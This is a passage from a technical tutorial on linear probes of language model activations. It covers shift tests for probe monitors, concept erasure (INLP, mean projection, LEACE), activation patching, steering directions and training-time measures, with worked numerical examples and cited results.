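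Accuracy at that token changed by only 0.31 points on average. But if 14 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 28 verdicts have changed. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two runs agree on each example. Khatri had to discard the results from one setting because Gemma-3-4B's activations became too large to represent in a common 16-bit format.

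### A minimum set of shift tests

For each test below, the researcher should report the AUROC of both the old probe and a newly trained one, along with the old probe's true and false positive rates at its original threshold. The researcher should also report how well a simple alternative performs, such as a text-only classifier or the model's own answer. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06, so detecting a drop of 0.03 requires a larger test set. These tests add to those in earlier sections, which cover confounder sets, long inputs and typing errors.

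1. Rewrite the test examples in at least two other styles and under a different system prompt, keeping their content and labels.
2. Hold out whole topics while keeping the format the same.
3. Use at least two datasets that other people built for the same property, and report each one separately.
4. Test on text that the monitored model wrote itself, ideally in answer to prompts for which another author's answers are also available.
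5. Combine two of these changes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in keeping track of who has which obligation beat the model's own confidence in all six models after each of three single changes. After two changes at once, it did so in five.
6. Repeat the main test whenever the model changes, and reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic even if the AUROC has held up.
7. Run the same examples twice under the batch sizes and precision of the real service, and count the verdicts that differ. If the probe reads generated text, count separately the cases in which the text itself changed.

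## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every test described so far and still read information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced such cases on purpose. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so encoding it could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

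With one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar, and no difference exceeded 2.7 points in any network. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the same type of network started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

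These networks were far simpler than transformers, which have even more room for unused information because predicting all kinds of text rewards encoding much more than any one task needs. Researchers therefore have to change a model's activations to find out whether it uses a property.

### Erasing a property step by step

If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information from its activations should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2020) turned this idea into a procedure.

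1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation h that lies along the probe's weights w: h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered activations and measure how much worse it does.
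5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions.
6. Give the model the true labels as extra inputs, retrain its last step, and check whether performance recovers.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For the activation (1, 0.4) and the weights (1.2, −0.5) from the opening example, h·w is 1.0 and ‖w‖² is 1.69, so the projection gives about (0.29, 0.70). The projection makes the weighted sum 0 for every activation, so the old probe now gives every token the same score. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats.

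Step 5 checks whether the damage comes from removing this property or from removing so many directions. Step 6 checks whether losing the property explains the damage. If the true labels don't restore performance, the erasure also removed something else.

The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, in percent. Before erasure, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time. The words were visible in its input, so BERT mostly had to reproduce them.

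| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
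| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, yet erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess hidden words instead, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did, so the last step may use them a little.

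The first row is hard to interpret because INLP left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties, but with so few properties, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that a property can be decodable without being important.

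### One projection instead of hundreds

An example shows why INLP removes so much. Suppose the negative examples are centred at (0, 0) and the positive ones at (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, but the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). The two coordinates share most of their noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second cancels much of the noise in the first. The standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.6, while the difference between the class means stays at 1. The best probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a probe that uses the mean difference.

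INLP first removes (1, −0.8). The remaining direction, (0.8, 1), still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.63, so INLP removes it too, which leaves nothing. Mean projection instead removes the mean-difference direction, which here is the first coordinate. It leaves the second coordinate, which has the same average in both classes. A property with several classes takes one projection per class.

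A third method, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, makes the smallest change that removes the linear information. It computes

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of all activations. The formula first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix P then picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and the last factor undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)

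In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value that the second coordinate predicts for it. If the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its overall average. *LEACE* also describes an "oracle" version for researchers who know the label of every text they want to alter. In the example, this version shifts each class by only half a unit, so the average squared change is 0.25.

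After LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations. This guarantee holds for convex losses, such as logistic loss, on the distribution used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it does not cover AUROC. Suppose four positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and all negatives score 0. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But three of the four positives still rank above every negative, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Nonlinear information can also survive, and the model's MLP blocks may be able to use it.

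*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The next table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with accuracy after random removal in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was again 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
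|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions, and erasure did more damage than random removal every time. Restoring the true labels brought accuracy back to almost 97% with both methods, but only to 87% for grammatical relations with INLP. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points with mean projection and LEACE, compared with 87 points with INLP. BERT's last step therefore seems to use these properties, but far less than INLP suggests.

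The size of the effect still depends on the method. New probes did about equally badly after mean projection and LEACE, but mean projection did more damage for every property, probably because it also removes information that merely correlates with the property. It is also sensitive to outliers, which can shift a class average. Removing a random direction is a lenient control for either method, since a random direction typically carries about 1/768 of the variance and a difference between classes may carry much more. Erasing an unrelated property with a similar share of the variance would be a stricter control.

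### A property that BERT does use

The clearest results come from Lasri and colleagues, who used INLP to erase grammatical number from BERT before it chose between "goes" and "go". They fitted one set of directions to nouns and another to verbs, then tested each set on both. Erasing the noun directions impaired the choice at the subject but had little effect at the hidden verb, where only erasing the verb directions had a large effect. This makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation and suggests that BERT encodes the number of nouns and verbs separately.

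The effect also depended on the layer. Erasing number at the subject lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. By then the information had moved from the subject to the verb, mostly through other words in the sentence. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while stopping all words from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. A researcher who erased number only at the subject in layer 10 would have found no effect, even though probes can still read number there almost perfectly.

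### Erasing the wrong thing

The methods above all assume that the directions they remove encode the property. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this assumption can fail for a trained probe even under ideal conditions. The theorem covers max-margin probes, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when the classes are separable.

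Consider a model that classifies people's professions from the second coordinate below and never uses the first, which encodes gender.

| Gender label | Activation (gender, profession) | After one INLP step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate predicts gender perfectly, and profession is unrelated to the gender label in these data. But a boundary that uses gender alone passes within 1 unit of two examples. A boundary with weights (1, 1) is about 1.41 units from all four examples, so a max-margin probe also uses profession. Projecting out (1, 1) destroys the profession information in two of the four examples and leaves gender intact in the other two. The profession classifier then gets worse, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using gender.

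Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on sentence inference, sentiment, tweets and synthetic data. INLP removed more task information the more strongly the property correlated with the main task, until the classifier performed at chance. Here the mean difference points along gender alone, so mean projection would have left profession intact. But if most people of one gender in the data had the same profession, the class averages would also differ in profession. Erasure, like probing, therefore needs balanced data.

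Researchers can measure, at least approximately, whether an intervention changes the property it targets and leaves others unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate "validation probes" on new data in which the target property and a second property were independent. An intervention is complete if the validation probe for the target property predicts the intended value afterwards. It is selective if the probe for the second property makes the same prediction as before. This is a different sense of selectivity from the one in the control-task measure. The overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.64.

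One study tested six intervention methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT, with the number of another noun as the second property. None was reliable at every layer. Methods that switch the property's value, such as from singular to plural, were far more reliable than INLP and another method that erases the property. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's choice of verb more.

Their standard for erasure is strict because the validation probe must give equal probabilities for every activation. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection removes all linear information about the class, but a probe with weights (1, −0.8) still gives varying scores because the second coordinate varies. LEACE would meet the standard because the two terms in the probe's score would cancel exactly. Canby and colleagues tested neither method, so their results are stronger evidence against INLP than against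 erasure in general.

### Swapping the property between two texts

Activation patching tests whether the probe's direction is enough to change the output, while erasure tests whether the model needs it. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in the property, such as "The boy with the keys" and "The boys with the keys", and runs the model on both. With activations h₁ and h₂ at the same layer and position, the patched activation is

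h₂′ = h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The patched activation has the first input's value along w and the second input's values in all directions perpendicular to w. For example, with w = (1, 0), patching (1, 0.4) into (−1, 0.8) gives (1, 0.8). The model then continues from the patched activation. If it now gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock" after the plural subject, the probe's direction carries information about grammatical number that the model can use.

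Patching is a gentler intervention than erasure because the model itself produced the new value along w. But as Barez and colleagues note, the result depends on the layer, component and token the researcher chooses. The two inputs should also differ only in the property, because patching also transfers the part of any other difference that lies along w.

Two further swaps help interpret the result. Swapping between inputs that share the property should change the output little. Swapping everything except the part along w shows whether the rest of the activation can change the output by itself. Gilg and colleagues swapped the whole activation in their experiments on preferences between tasks. This showed that the token carried the choice in certain layers, but not that their probe's direction carried it.

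### Why the best probe may steer badly

Steering adds a direction to the activations without using a second input. Researchers often use a probe's weights as that direction, but a good direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. In the two-coordinate example, adding (1, 0) to the negative examples gives them the same distribution as the positive ones. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, although the classes don't differ there. The second weight cancels noise when the probe reads an activation, which steering doesn't require.

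The probe's score does not show this problem. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises the score x₁ − 0.8x₂ by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe's weights raises it by 1.28. But if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the second push has 78% of the effect of the first. If they weight both coordinates as the probe does, the probe's weights steer better. The researcher therefore has to measure the model's behaviour to find out which direction works better.

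Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison with a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the mean difference Δμ:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. The table applies the formula to the example, where the average within-class variance is 1.

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Share of a push that lies along the class difference |
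|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 78% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 93% |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 99.7% |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 100% |

They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in the same three models as in their depth sweep, and again compared the directions at a fixed side effect. They measured the side effect by how much steering changed next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence).

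In all six combinations of model and property, probing worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no other direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference.

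For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. But Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the sentiment directions to reviews and steered on different prompts. When they matched the texts, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering.

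It also appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property in their depth sweep. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes cases where the best steering directions were only as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions were. The layers of one model are also not independent tests. Even so, the results make it unwise to steer with a probe's weights without first trying the mean difference.

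A researcher can recover the difference between the class means, up to scale, by multiplying a linear discriminant's weights by the covariance of the activations. In the example, multiplying the weights (1, −0.8) by the within-class covariance gives (0.36, 0). Trained probes follow this formula less exactly, especially when they have more coordinates than examples.

### Moving probes and steering directions between models

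Reading and steering also need different rules when a direction moves from model A to model B. If a linear map predicts A's activations from B's, so that h_A ≈ M h_B + b, then a probe's score is

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + constant.

The probe's weights in B are therefore Mᵀw, where M is the map from B to A. A steering direction is a change in A's activations, so translating it requires a map from A to B. For a pure rotation, such as the one Alpman and Altun used to translate probes, the two rules give the same vector.

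Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps to 12,800 neutral texts and tested all six ordered pairs of models on both properties. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. Translated mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 cases this was less than the probe kept. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When the distance between the classes was measured in standard deviations instead, the probes kept 65% to 79% of it, which was more than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

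### When steering fails or succeeds for the wrong reason

A steering test can fail even if the model uses the property. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate them after each sentence on qualities such as happiness and fear. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings from the model's activations on the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding a probe's weights to the activations at a single layer did not change the ratings.

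Probes at later layers showed that the effect began where Bigelow and colleagues had intervened and faded within a few layers. When they steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. Steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer. A researcher who had steered only with the probe's weights at one layer might have concluded that the model didn't use this information.

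Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers corrected the change. The weights may instead have pushed the activations mostly along directions that later layers do not use. Adding a probe's weights always raises that probe's score, so the effect at the steered layer is not evidence that the push changed anything the model uses.

Erasing a property can also leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that property. The model may store it in two places, either of which is enough for the task, or the information may already have moved to another token. A null result is more informative if the researcher tries several layers, positions and intervention strengths, and shows that the same set-up detects an effect for a direction known to affect the output.

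Even a successful steering test can be hard to interpret, as another of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments shows. They asked the three models factual questions and steered them toward "unknown". Steering made a model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where its wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect made models decline 1 to 9 points more often on the questions with varying answers, so part of the effect came from disturbing answers that were already unstable.

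It is also unclear what the direction represents. Sadeghi and Becker labelled a question "unknown" if none of the model's six answers was correct, and the model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of these questions. The direction may therefore encode a tendency to decline more than any recognition of missing knowledge. Steering the model along this direction rarely corrected a wrong answer.

### When training acts on a property

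*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* also compares what a probe reads with what the model uses during training. It follows 12 properties, from word frequency to named entities, through 19 checkpoints of two small Pythia models. At each checkpoint, it fits a linear probe and measures how strongly the training loss depends on the probe's directions.

The measure uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how much a very small change in an activation would change the loss. The paper computes the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's directions and compares it with the share expected for the same number of random directions. In a model with 1,024 coordinates, 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% on average. If the probe's 15 directions capture 6%, the loss is about four times as sensitive to them as to random directions, which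 scores log₂(4) = 2. Subtracting a control-task probe's score from this score gives the property's "Concept Energy".

Concept Energy reached its first peak before decodability rose most steeply for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. However, this order depends on which point in the build-up of Concept Energy is compared. Half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 of 12 properties in each model.

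Probe accuracy and model behaviour did not change together during training. In the smaller model, a probe's accuracy at predicting whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own accuracy on subject–verb agreement improved fastest around step 1,400. The models' predictions matched simple word frequencies most closely at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then moved away from them, but probes could still read word frequency just as well.

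Concept Energy doesn't establish whether the model uses a property. A very small push may have a very different effect from erasing the property altogether, and the probe's directions may include correlates of it. The paper warns against citing the measure as evidence of use.
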